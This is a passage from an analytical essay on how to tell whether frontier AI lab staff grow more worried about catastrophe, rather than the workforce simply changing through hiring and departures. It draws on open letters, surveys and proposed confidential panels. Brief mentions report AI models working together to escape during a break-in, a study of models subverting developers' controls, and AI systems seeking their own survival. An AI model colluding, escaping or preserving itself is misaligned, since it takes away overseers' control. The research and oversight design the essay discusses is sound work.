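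Two current Anthropic employees publicly supported parts of Coxon's account, including Evan Hubinger, who gave his estimate of more than 10 percent in reply to Coxon's posts. Coxon left and Hubinger stayed, though they seem to agree that the danger is serious. They may disagree about whether working at a lab helps. For someone who accepts the theory Coxon described, a higher risk is a stronger reason to stay, because it matters more that the most careful company reaches advanced AI first. The less worried employees could then be the ones who leave, which would raise the lab's average estimate of the risk instead of lowering it.

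The other was Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team. Posting in a personal capacity, he wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, the people who make a lab's decisions are more concerned than its average employee, and the lab could hire thousands of unworried junior staff without much effect on what it does.

Several things could explain why, as Marks says, senior people worry more. They may know more about the newest models. They may have absorbed the company's outlook over several years, or the company may promote people who share it. Or they may have joined early, when a small lab with a reputation for caution attracted more worried recruits. At least 82 percent of the company's staff arrived after 2024, so seniority and early arrival probably overlap a good deal. Marks also gives no figures, and he is better placed to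 know about Anthropic than about other developers. Axios reported in February that most people at the labs remained bullish about steering the technology without damage to society, but cited no survey. Both accounts could be true, since someone can expect to succeed and still see a 10 percent chance of disaster.

Statements by insiders occasionally help show whether people who stay at a lab are changing their minds. In February, Hieu Pham, then at OpenAI, wrote, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing". The word "finally" suggests that he had changed his mind while still employed there. He gave no probability, and a later statement would be needed to show whether the change lasted. Measuring how often staff change their minds requires tracking those who stay, even though resignations draw attention to those who leave.

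### Open letters

"Pacing the Frontier", a public statement by employees of frontier AI companies, offers a much larger sample of insiders. According to Nolan, the signers called for tools to deliberately slow the pace of automated AI development. When akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signers on 28 July, it had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic had 533 signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total later passed 1,300.

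The list doesn't give the share of each lab's staff who signed, but the headcounts allow a rough estimate. Anthropic's 533 signers were about 10 percent of the 5,300 people it had two months later, and OpenAI's 330 were about 7 percent of the 4,500 it had in March. The real gap is probably wider, because in July Anthropic had fewer than 5,300 people and OpenAI probably had more than 4,500. Google's share can't be estimated even roughly, because its signers came from both inside and outside DeepMind.

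Anthropic's higher signing rate fits Coxon's view that its staff take the risks more seriously, but roughly nine in ten people at each company hadn't signed. Some of them must have been unworried, but others may have missed the letter, disliked its demand, feared the consequences of signing or preferred to argue internally. The signatures therefore give the minimum number of people willing to endorse one statement by one date. They don't measure average belief, so they can't be used to supply values for S, J or L.

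Employees at some labs also risked little by signing, because their leaders had signed too, and doing the same may even have pleased their bosses. The list includes Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and Meta AI's chief scientist. A recruiter, an account executive and a content producer signed as well as safety researchers, which could mean that concern had spread widely or that signing had become normal.

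The anonymous entries could help separate these explanations, because they still list an employer. If a much larger share of signers hid their names at one lab than at another, that would suggest signers there felt less safe. The measure would be crude, since some people hide their names from strangers online rather than from their managers.

Lab employees had also signed earlier letters. The one-sentence statement of 2023 called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority like pandemics and nuclear war. In 2024 a small group of current and former employees asked for the freedom to warn the public about AI. Matching names across these letters, and adding each person's employment history, would sort the 2026 signers into useful groups:

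| Signed in 2023? | At the same lab on both dates? | What a signature in 2026 could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A stayer who was already worried, or who has become more so |
| No | Yes | A stayer who has changed their mind, missed the earlier letter, or finds it safer to sign now |
| Yes | No, joined since | A joiner who arrived worried |
| No | No, joined since | A joiner whose starting belief is unknown |

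Researchers would also need to look at people who signed in 2023 but not in 2026. These people may have left the industry, become less worried or objected to the new demand. The 267 anonymous signers couldn't be matched.

Anthropic had about 300 employees in late 2023, so at least 233 of its 533 signers, or 44 percent, must have joined after that. Much of any rise in its number of signers since 2023 would therefore come from staff growth. Moves between labs would also complicate the count. Leike left OpenAI in 2024 and appears on the 2026 list under Anthropic, so someone comparing the two labs' totals could mistake his change of employer for a change in how worried each lab was.

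Even perfect matching would miss some changes of mind, because a signature, like party membership, changes only when a person's view crosses a threshold. Amodei signed in both 2023 and 2026, but he wrote in September that he had become convinced only over the previous few months that the industry must slow down.

The wording of the three letters also sets different thresholds for signing, so who signs can change even if nobody's view of the risk does. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 2 percent might sign the 2026 statement because tools for slowing down seem worth having even against a small risk, while a colleague at 40 percent might refuse because the tools seem far too weak. A person who agreed in 2023 that extinction deserved attention could also reasonably oppose a slowdown that they thought would help less careful companies.

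Coxon, Wang and Achiam were all on the list of signers in July, and all three had left their labs, or reportedly left, by 1 October. Their departures don't show that signers leave more often, because at the Stanford study's average turnover about 21 of the 867 named signers would have left in those nine weeks anyway. To find out whether signers do leave more often, someone would have to trace all of them and similar colleagues who didn't sign.

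### Surveys

Surveys can reach people who never post or sign anything, but most surveys about AI risk cover researchers in general, not lab staff in particular. The best known are a series by the research organisation AI Impacts. Nolan reports that in its 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10 percent when the question was specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI.

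Those two answers are hard to reconcile. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so a consistent person can't rate it as more likely than extinction from AI advances by any route. If the same people answered both questions, many were inconsistent. If different people did, either the groups differed or the wording affected their answers. The higher figure is double the lower one, and a lab that changed its survey's wording between two years could easily mistake a gap that large for staff changing their minds.

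Nolan calls the survey's 10 percent close to Hubinger's estimate, but Hubinger's is more alarming because he meant everyone dying within ten years. The survey question, as she describes it, included outcomes short of extinction and set no deadline.

In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in major conferences and journals. The series is a repeated cross-section, so differences between rounds reflect both changes of mind and changes in who publishes. Field cites the 2023 survey as evidence that the release of ChatGPT changed researchers' expectations of human-level AI. That is plausible, because a sudden change after a famous event looks more like people changing their minds than turnover. Still, machine learning was attracting newcomers quickly, and people who joined because ChatGPT impressed them would also have raised average expectations.

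Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring whether people change their minds in 2019, when they re-contacted respondents to an earlier survey by Grace and others, although people who reply twice may not be typical. Field cites their work for a median forecast of human-level AI by 2060. Someone could move their forecast ten years earlier and remain confident that the outcome will be safe, so a forecast of this kind doesn't measure beliefs about risk.

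The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel goes further by questioning the same people repeatedly. But we could learn about one lab from it only if enough members worked there and their results were published separately.

Field put nine statements about AI to the same people twice, only minutes apart. In between, each person read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a news article that avoided the subject of existential risk. Because the texts were assigned at random, a difference between the groups afterwards would come from the reading and not from who chose to read which text. But the design can't show whether any effect lasted until the next day, or whether colleagues' arguments work in the same way over a year.

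Another of Field's findings illustrates how hard it is to separate persuasion from selection. The least concerned people were the least familiar with AI safety ideas such as instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, including their own survival. Field concludes that safety advocates should start by explaining these concepts. Learning about them may well make people more worried, but worried people also have more reason to learn about them. A lab that found the same correlation among its staff couldn't tell from one survey whether a training course would change anyone's mind.

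A much larger survey appears to show that hardly anyone in the field worries about extinction. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. Only 3 percent named existential risk, and another 4 percent named the alignment and control of AI. Misuse, misinformation and jobs came up more often than existential risk. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 percent figure was consistent between academia and industry.

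The contrast with the AI Impacts survey is smaller than it looks. Field reports that roughly 40 percent of that survey's respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 percent, but a researcher can believe that and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they could foresee the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. That is a fair criticism of the forecasts, but their own question about researchers' greatest worry measures priorities, so their 3 percent can't serve as an estimate of how many researchers think catastrophe is likely.

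The survey's date matters more for anyone interested in the labs of 2026. O'Donovan and colleagues published their paper in March 2026, but they collected the answers in June and July 2024, two years before the Hugging Face break-in. The 3 percent and the 1,134 signatures of July 2026 come from different people answering different questions in different years, so the contrast between them is not good evidence of a dramatic change of mind.

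The researchers invited 99,516 people who had written recent papers, and the final data includes 4,260 of them, or 4.3 percent. The reported response rate is higher, at 7.6 percent, because it counts everyone who started the survey. People with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to finish, and it is hard to say which way that would push the results.

None of this work isolates the staff of one frontier lab and follows them over time:

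| Survey | People questioned | Same people twice? | Can readers isolate lab staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts series | Published AI researchers, 2,778 of them in 2023 | No, a new sample each round | No, it reports on the field as a whole |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | AI researchers, some from an earlier survey | Yes, for those re-contacted | No, it describes researchers in general |
| Field, 2025 | 111 experts, 18 of them in industry | Yes, but within one sitting | No, industry is a single group |
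| O’Donovan and colleagues, fieldwork in 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers | No | No, the comparison is by sector |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | Experts and forecasters | Yes, repeatedly | Only if it publishes results by employer |

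## The data that would settle the question

A frontier lab could collect the missing data itself. It would need a dated list of its staff, a quarterly survey, and a record of who took part in each major decision about risk. The survey would take each employee only a few minutes, but getting honest answers from people who fear for their jobs would be much harder and would depend largely on who keeps the answers.

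### Whom to ask, and when

The staff roster lists everyone's start date, department, seniority and leaving date. Researchers can use it to calculate the shares of joiners (e) and leavers (x) and to see who hasn't answered the survey. Each person gets a pseudonym, a random code that stays the same from their job offer until a year after they leave, so researchers can follow one person's answers without knowing whose they are.

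Every employee would answer the same questions about risk when they receive an offer, on their first day, every quarter after that, and when they leave. The offer-stage answers would show what recruits believed before they joined, which separates selection from socialisation. Candidates may say what they think an employer wants to hear, so an outside organisation should ask the offer-stage questions once the offer is final. Asking again on the first day would identify people who changed their views to fit the lab before they started.

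The survey should also follow people who turn the lab down, because they see the same public news as the recruits but don't work there. Suppose both groups averaged 12 percent at the offer, and a year later the recruits average 18 and the others 15. Public events then probably explain about 3 points of the recruits' rise, and working at the lab the other 3. A survey of staff alone can't separate these effects. The comparison is imperfect, since many people who decline one lab will join another and absorb its views. The 3 points from working at the lab also combine the effects of colleagues' arguments and of what recruits learn about unreleased models, and only what they learn about the models is new evidence about the technology.

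Quarterly surveys catch most of the people who change their minds and then quit. At the Stanford study's average turnover of 13 percent a year, about 3.4 percent of staff leave in a quarter. The exit survey covers those who become alarmed and resign within weeks. Frequent surveys also collect at least three answers from most people, which researchers need to tell a lasting change of mind from a passing one. A small random group could answer twice within a fortnight to show how much answers vary when little has happened.

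Leavers should answer again six and twelve months after they go, because some will be guarded at first, especially if they still hold shares they can't sell. Their later answers also help estimate what the staff would now believe if nobody had left.

Repeated questioning may change people's answers. An employee who has to name a probability four times a year might think harder about the risk, or just copy the last answer. To check for this, the survey could leave out a random tenth of the staff until the end of each year. If their average then differs clearly from everyone else's, the questioning has probably changed the answers.

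### The core question

The question has to fix the catastrophe, the date and the conditions. One possible wording is:

> How likely is it that, by 31 December 2040, AI will have caused the deaths of at least one billion people within a 12-month period? Count deaths from AI systems acting on their own and from people using AI deliberately to kill. Take account of any laws, agreements or pauses you expect. Answer from 0 to 100 percent, with decimals if you like.

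This wording leaves out a permanent loss of control in which few people die. Some staff may fear that outcome just as much. A separate question should cover it, because a single question about both would be as vague as asking about "doom".

Two follow-up questions would ask for the same probability if the leading developers and governments agree on binding limits to AI progress by 2030, and if they don't. Suppose an employee answers 5 percent with limits, 25 percent without them and 21 percent overall. Her answers imply that she gives the limits a chance of

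(25 − 21) / (25 − 5) = 20 percent.

If her overall answer falls to 17 percent a year later and the other two stay the same, the implied chance has doubled to 40 percent. She has become more hopeful about other people but hasn't changed her view of the technology. The overall answer should lie between the other two, and the survey form could flag any that doesn't.

When a question asks about the risk by a fixed date, answers can fall as the date approaches even if nobody changes their mind. Someone who thinks the catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening in any given year should answer 13.1 percent at the end of 2026, when 14 years remain, and 9.6 percent at the end of 2030, when ten remain. Asking about "the next ten years" as well would help, because this person would answer 9.6 percent both times.

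The survey should also include a question about whether the lab ought to delay its next model by six months even if no rival does. People can grow more worried about AI and yet less willing to have their lab stop alone, as may have happened at Anthropic in February 2026.

Once the survey begins, its wording should stay the same, even if it later seems clumsy. If a change is unavoidable, half the staff should get the old version and half the new one for one quarter, to show how much the wording affects the answers.

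### How many people

Suppose the study should have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change of 3 points in the stayers' average, and only a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of stayers it needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / 3²,

where s is the standard deviation of individual changes, a measure of how much they differ from person to person. If s is 15 points, n is about 196. With two independent samples, as in a repeated cross-section, the survey would need about 697 people each time if individual beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points. Both standard deviations are assumptions, since nobody has measured either at a lab.

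The panel needs fewer people because it compares each employee with their own earlier answer. How many fewer depends on how closely the two answers are related:

| Correlation between a person's two answers | Standard deviation of changes | Stayers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 points | 348 |
| 0.72 | 15 points | 196 |
| 0.9 | 9 points | 70 |

The study would have to invite about 440 people to get 196 complete pairs of responses. This assumes that 60 percent answer the first survey, 87 percent of those are still at the lab a year later, and 85 percent of those who stayed answer again. A lab with thousands of staff can manage that easily. It should probably invite everyone, because researchers would need a sample of this size in each department or hire cohort to detect a 3-point change within it.

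Leavers take longer to study because there are fewer of them. Among 1,000 staff, about 130 would leave in a year, enough to detect a gap of roughly 5 points between leavers and stayers. With the 34 who would leave in a quarter, only gaps of about 10 points or more would be detectable. Missing a small gap matters little for the staff average, because a 5-point gap at 13 percent turnover moves it by only 0.7 points.

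The survey is least precise for executives, whose beliefs matter most to the lab's stance. If ten people make the lab's decisions and their answers vary as much as everyone else's, the survey can reliably detect a shift in their average only if it is about 13 points or more. Averaging four quarterly answers before an event and four after it would lower that threshold to between 6 and 7 points, if most of the variation is temporary.

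### The cost of silence

Suppose 60 percent of staff answer, and their risk estimates average 20 percent. The average for all staff could be anywhere from 12 percent (0.6 × 20), if everyone who didn't answer would have said zero, to 52 percent, if they would all have said 100. These worst-case bounds are 40 points apart, and they would still be 10 points apart if 90 percent of staff answered.

The bounds on a change are wider. If the same 60 percent of staff answer both surveys and their average rises by 3 points, the average change among all staff could be anything from −38 to +42 points. Those extremes are implausible, but they show how much the usual conclusion depends on assuming that people who didn't answer resemble those who did. It is more useful to calculate how different the nonrespondents would have to be to overturn that conclusion. In this case, the staff as a whole grew more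 worried unless the nonrespondents' worry fell by at least 4.5 points on average.

Unanswered surveys would be especially hard to interpret at OpenAI. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October believe it fired them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account. Employees who believe the researchers may ignore an outsider's survey because they are worried about risk.

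Researchers can narrow the bounds by trying very hard to reach a few of the silent people, which may do more good than sending everyone another reminder. Suppose they pick 100 at random, offer a private call with someone outside the lab, and persuade 90 to answer. These 90 represent nine-tenths of the silent group, so the views of only about 4 percent of staff remain unknown. The gap between the worst-case bounds shrinks from 40 points to 4, plus a sampling error of just under 2 points either way.

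### Protecting people who answer

A list experiment lets people reveal a belief without stating it. Half the staff, chosen at random, see four harmless statements, such as "I have lived abroad", and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four and a fifth: "I think AI is at least 10 percent likely to kill a billion people by 2040." If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.1, about 30 percent of staff hold the sensitive belief. Anyone who reports that all five are true reveals that they hold it, so the harmless statements should rarely all apply to one person.

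A list experiment is less precise than a direct question. With 1,000 staff and counts that have a standard deviation of 1, its estimate of 30 percent has a standard error of 6.3 percentage points, against 1.4 for a direct question. It would need about 19 times as many people to be as precise.

Randomised response is more efficient. Each employee privately rolls a die, answers "yes" on a one and "no" on a six whatever they believe, and otherwise answers truthfully. If the true share is π, the share who say yes is

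1/6 + (4/6) × π.

If 30 percent say yes, π is therefore 20 percent. Only 56 percent of the people who said yes hold the belief, so a manager who sees one yes can't be sure that person holds it. The survey needs about three times as many people to match the precision of a direct question. Staff have to trust the method and follow the instructions, and some will refuse to say yes when the roll of the die requires it.

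Both methods work best for a single survey. If employees roll again each quarter, a believer says yes five times out of six and a non-believer only once in six. The chance that a person holds the belief is 56 percent after one yes, 86 percent after two and 97 percent after three. Keeping the first roll for every survey doesn't protect privacy either. A person whose roll dictates the answer will always give the same one, so a switch from no to yes reveals that the person answered truthfully both times and changed their mind.

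A list experiment can estimate how many stayers held a belief on each date, but it can't show which of them changed their minds. If the survey reuses the same harmless statements, a rise in someone's count from two to three may also reveal their answer.

The main survey therefore needs to ask for direct answers and protect staff through how it stores them. One organisation could hold the names and codes and another the codes and answers, so that neither could match a person to a belief. A list experiment with a random subset of staff could check for changes in candour. If the share who admit to the belief falls from 30 to 10 percent after a dismissal but the list estimate stays near 30, staff have probably become more cautious about answering rather than less worried. With 1,000 staff, the comparison could detect only a change of about 20 percentage points or more.

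Published averages can also reveal a person's answer. Suppose a department of 20 averages 15 percent, one person leaves, and the other 19 still give the same answers and average 13. Anyone can work out that the leaver said

20 × 15 − 19 × 13 = 53 percent.

The study should publish results only for large groups, round the figures, and combine departures over several quarters. After the last follow-up, destroying the list that links names to codes would limit what a court or later management could obtain.

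### Recording who decides

The survey alone can't detect reweighting. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that OpenAI moved work on biological and cyber risks into the teams that build its systems. The assessors may have gained or lost influence in the move, but a list of staff would look the same either way.

For every major decision about risk, the lab should record who proposed it, who gave advice, who could have blocked it and who made the final decision. The lab has to define "major" in advance, or it could leave out embarrassing cases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign page on OpenAI's nonprofit control, lists decisions that staff faced around the Hugging Face break-in: how to test a model of unknown ability, how to supervise it, what to do when models worked together to escape, and how soon to resume training. Model releases,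 changes to safety policies and positions on bills should also count as major.

Attendance is a poor measure of influence, since one person can say nothing in a meeting and another can settle the matter over lunch. Soon after each decision, participants could privately divide 100 points among the people who shaped it. Averaging the points each person received would give a rough weight for their influence.

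Suppose three executives put the risk at 5, 10 and 30 percent in January and have equal influence, so their weighted average is 15. By July the second has gone from 10 to 16 percent. The third now has half the influence and the others a quarter each, and the weighted average is 20.25. Kitagawa's method splits the rise of 5.25 points into

updating: 6 × 0.292, the second executive's average weight = 1.75

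reweighting: −0.083 × 5 − 0.083 × 13 + 0.167 × 30 = 3.5.

Two-thirds of the rise comes from reweighting, though only the second executive visibly changed their opinion. The influence weights are uncertain, so researchers should repeat the calculation with the final decision-maker holding most of the influence and check whether the result still holds.

### Who could hold the data

Employees are unlikely to be frank if their employer keeps the answers. The obvious outsiders to collect them are embedded evaluators, independent researchers who work inside a lab with access similar to an employee's. Amodei promised them in September 2026 and Altman quickly did the same, but neither plan mentions what staff believe. Amodei wanted evaluators to check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess whether its models and training are safe. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary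 for meaningful external testing* (2026), from Apollo Research, one of the evaluators, argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, controls and norms as on the model. Staff beliefs could count as part of those norms, which would give evaluators a reason to ask about them, although Apollo's examples concern monitoring and how a company responds to worrying behaviour.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, comes closest to the access a survey would need. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), six METR researchers have company computers and office space, and staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto what METR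 publishes. These terms don't seem to prevent METR from asking staff how dangerous they think AI is.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report already drew on an internal survey of how staff used its models, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Adding a question about risk would be easy, but asking staff whether the company's work could kill a billion people is far more sensitive than asking how they use its models.

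METR may still be the wrong organisation to hold individual answers. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, its proposed method for investigating incidents includes interviewing employees. Someone who says in the survey that the lab is reckless might later have to explain an accident to METR. The problem with Accenture, Anthropic's other embedded evaluator, is that Anthropic pays for the work and the two companies already run a joint business.

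The terms at OpenAI are much less suitable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project and calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. Neither project lasts long enough for a panel survey. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report, reports that Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to employees outside that list.

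Apollo's publication terms would cause even more trouble. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Nobody can independently establish what an employee privately believes, and OpenAI couldn't confirm it without learning the employee's answer. A survey would therefore need an exemption from this rule, though the rule may be reasonable for checking claims about a training run.

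The labs' worries about trade secrets create further obstacles. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October that measures under discussion included having lab employees watch embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Nobody should have to answer a confidential survey with a company observer in the room. The second measure would make it harder to follow people who move between labs, unless a separate organisation ran the survey at both.

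The audits that Illinois's SB 315 requires from 2028 are another possible source of data, but probably a weak one on beliefs, because auditors can check a lab's safeguards without asking what its engineers expect to happen by 2040. They would have more reason to examine records of risk decisions. State attorneys general might also request these records, since they secured commitments from OpenAI about such decisions, according to Not For Private Gain. In November, Amodei proposed that federal law require embedded evaluators, and legislators could add a confidential staff survey to that requirement.

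A university survey centre that takes no money from the labs would be a better place to keep the answers. It could store them under codes while a second organisation kept the names, and METR or a similar evaluator could check the roster and decision records on site. The labs would have to agree in advance that they couldn't block the results.

A publicly traded company may not want to announce that its staff put the chance of a billion deaths at 15 percent. But separating turnover from updating doesn't require that figure. Every term in the identity is a share of staff or a difference between averages, so the centre could publish how much stayers' estimates changed, and how joiners' and leavers' estimates compared with theirs, while keeping the average private.

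### What outsiders can do without a lab's help

Matching open-letter signatures to career histories is the best place for outsiders to start. The names and dates are public, everyone who signed saw the same text, and another team can check the matches. Comparing the 867 named signers of the July 2026 letter with the same number of similar colleagues who didn't sign would also test for selective exit. If 13 percent of the non-signers left within a year, the comparison could reliably detect a departure rate of about 17.5 percent among signers. It would probably miss a gap as small as the 2.6 percentage points that Fos and colleagues found among executives. Detecting a gap that small would take about 2,800 people in each group.

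The second source of data is what staff say in public. Researchers could collect each person's posts, essays and talks, remove names and dates, and have two readers independently rate how much danger each passage expresses. Unlike signatures, these ratings can show a person's view changing gradually, and they measure belief more directly than the email study did. But most employees never write about catastrophe, and the ones who do are aware that their employer can read it.

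AI could rate far more text than people can, but it might make mistakes. Researchers who relied on AI agents while investigating the Hugging Face break-in found the agents' analyses often lacked key details or were wrong and overconfident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). People should therefore check a random sample of the AI's ratings, especially for passages where someone seems to change their mind.

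Interviews with former staff are the weakest of the three for measuring beliefs, because leavers may differ from stayers and may misremember what they once thought. But interviews may be the best method outsiders have for studying reweighting, because former employees know who won arguments that never became public. In The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, for example, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler discusses how the company's culture shifted as it grew. An interviewer studying influence would separately ask several people about the same decision and look for dated messages or notes that support their accounts.

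Outsiders could also recruit a volunteer panel through staff members' personal contacts. If 300 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees joined, the worst-case bounds on all employees' average belief would span 94 points, so outsiders would learn almost nothing about how worried the staff are overall. They could still learn whether those 300 people were changing their minds, which nobody outside the labs can currently observe for a group of that size.

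### Deciding in advance what would count

Before the first survey, researchers should publish their rules for separating turnover from changed minds, because the choice of baseline or scale can change how much of the shift they attribute to each. They could reasonably compare joiners and leavers with stayers on the same date, add up the quarterly results, and report both percentage points and log-odds. If the larger cause differs between the two scales, the result is undecided.

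To explain a change in the lab's stance, the split should use the beliefs of the people who took part in the decisions, weighted by their influence. Researchers would add up the absolute sizes of the contributions from updating, reweighting and composition. A cause would count as the main one if it moved the weighted belief towards the new stance and made up more than half of the total. A separate calculation for the whole staff would show whether pressure from the wider staff was growing.

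In the invented lab from earlier, the staff average moved 14 points, 11 of them because of composition. But the influence-weighted belief moved 28 points, about 15.5 of them because of updating. If that lab had become more cautious, the rule would favour updating among its leaders as the explanation, even though its average employee had become calmer.

The following results would favour each explanation:

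| Explanation | Results in its favour | Results against it |
|---|---|---|
| Updating | The same decision-makers' answers move towards the new stance before the decision and stay there for two more quarters | Answers move only afterwards, or the list experiment suggests that only candour changed |
| Composition | New decision-makers already held different views when they received their offers, or those who left differed from those who stayed | Joiners and leavers held much the same views as stayers |
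| Reweighting | Individual answers hardly move, but people who favour the new stance gain influence | Influence stays with the same people in the same proportions |
| Incentives | Beliefs and influence hardly move, and the stance follows an election, share sale or new law, then shifts back when the pressure eases | The pressure eases and the stance holds |

The two conditional questions would show whether a lab's leaders had dropped a promise to pause because they had lost faith in other people. In that case, the implied chance of binding limits would fall while the leaders' answers with and without limits stayed the same. The rule should record this loss of faith separately from a change of mind about AI.

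If the survey finds no change in belief, the researchers shouldn't conclude from that alone that incentives caused the shift. With ten decision-makers surveyed once before and once after, the 95 percent range around their average change extends more than 9 points in each direction, so the survey could miss a substantial change of mind. The researchers should call the question undecided unless the decision records, such as a paper assessing the options against an election forecast, show what the executives were responding to.
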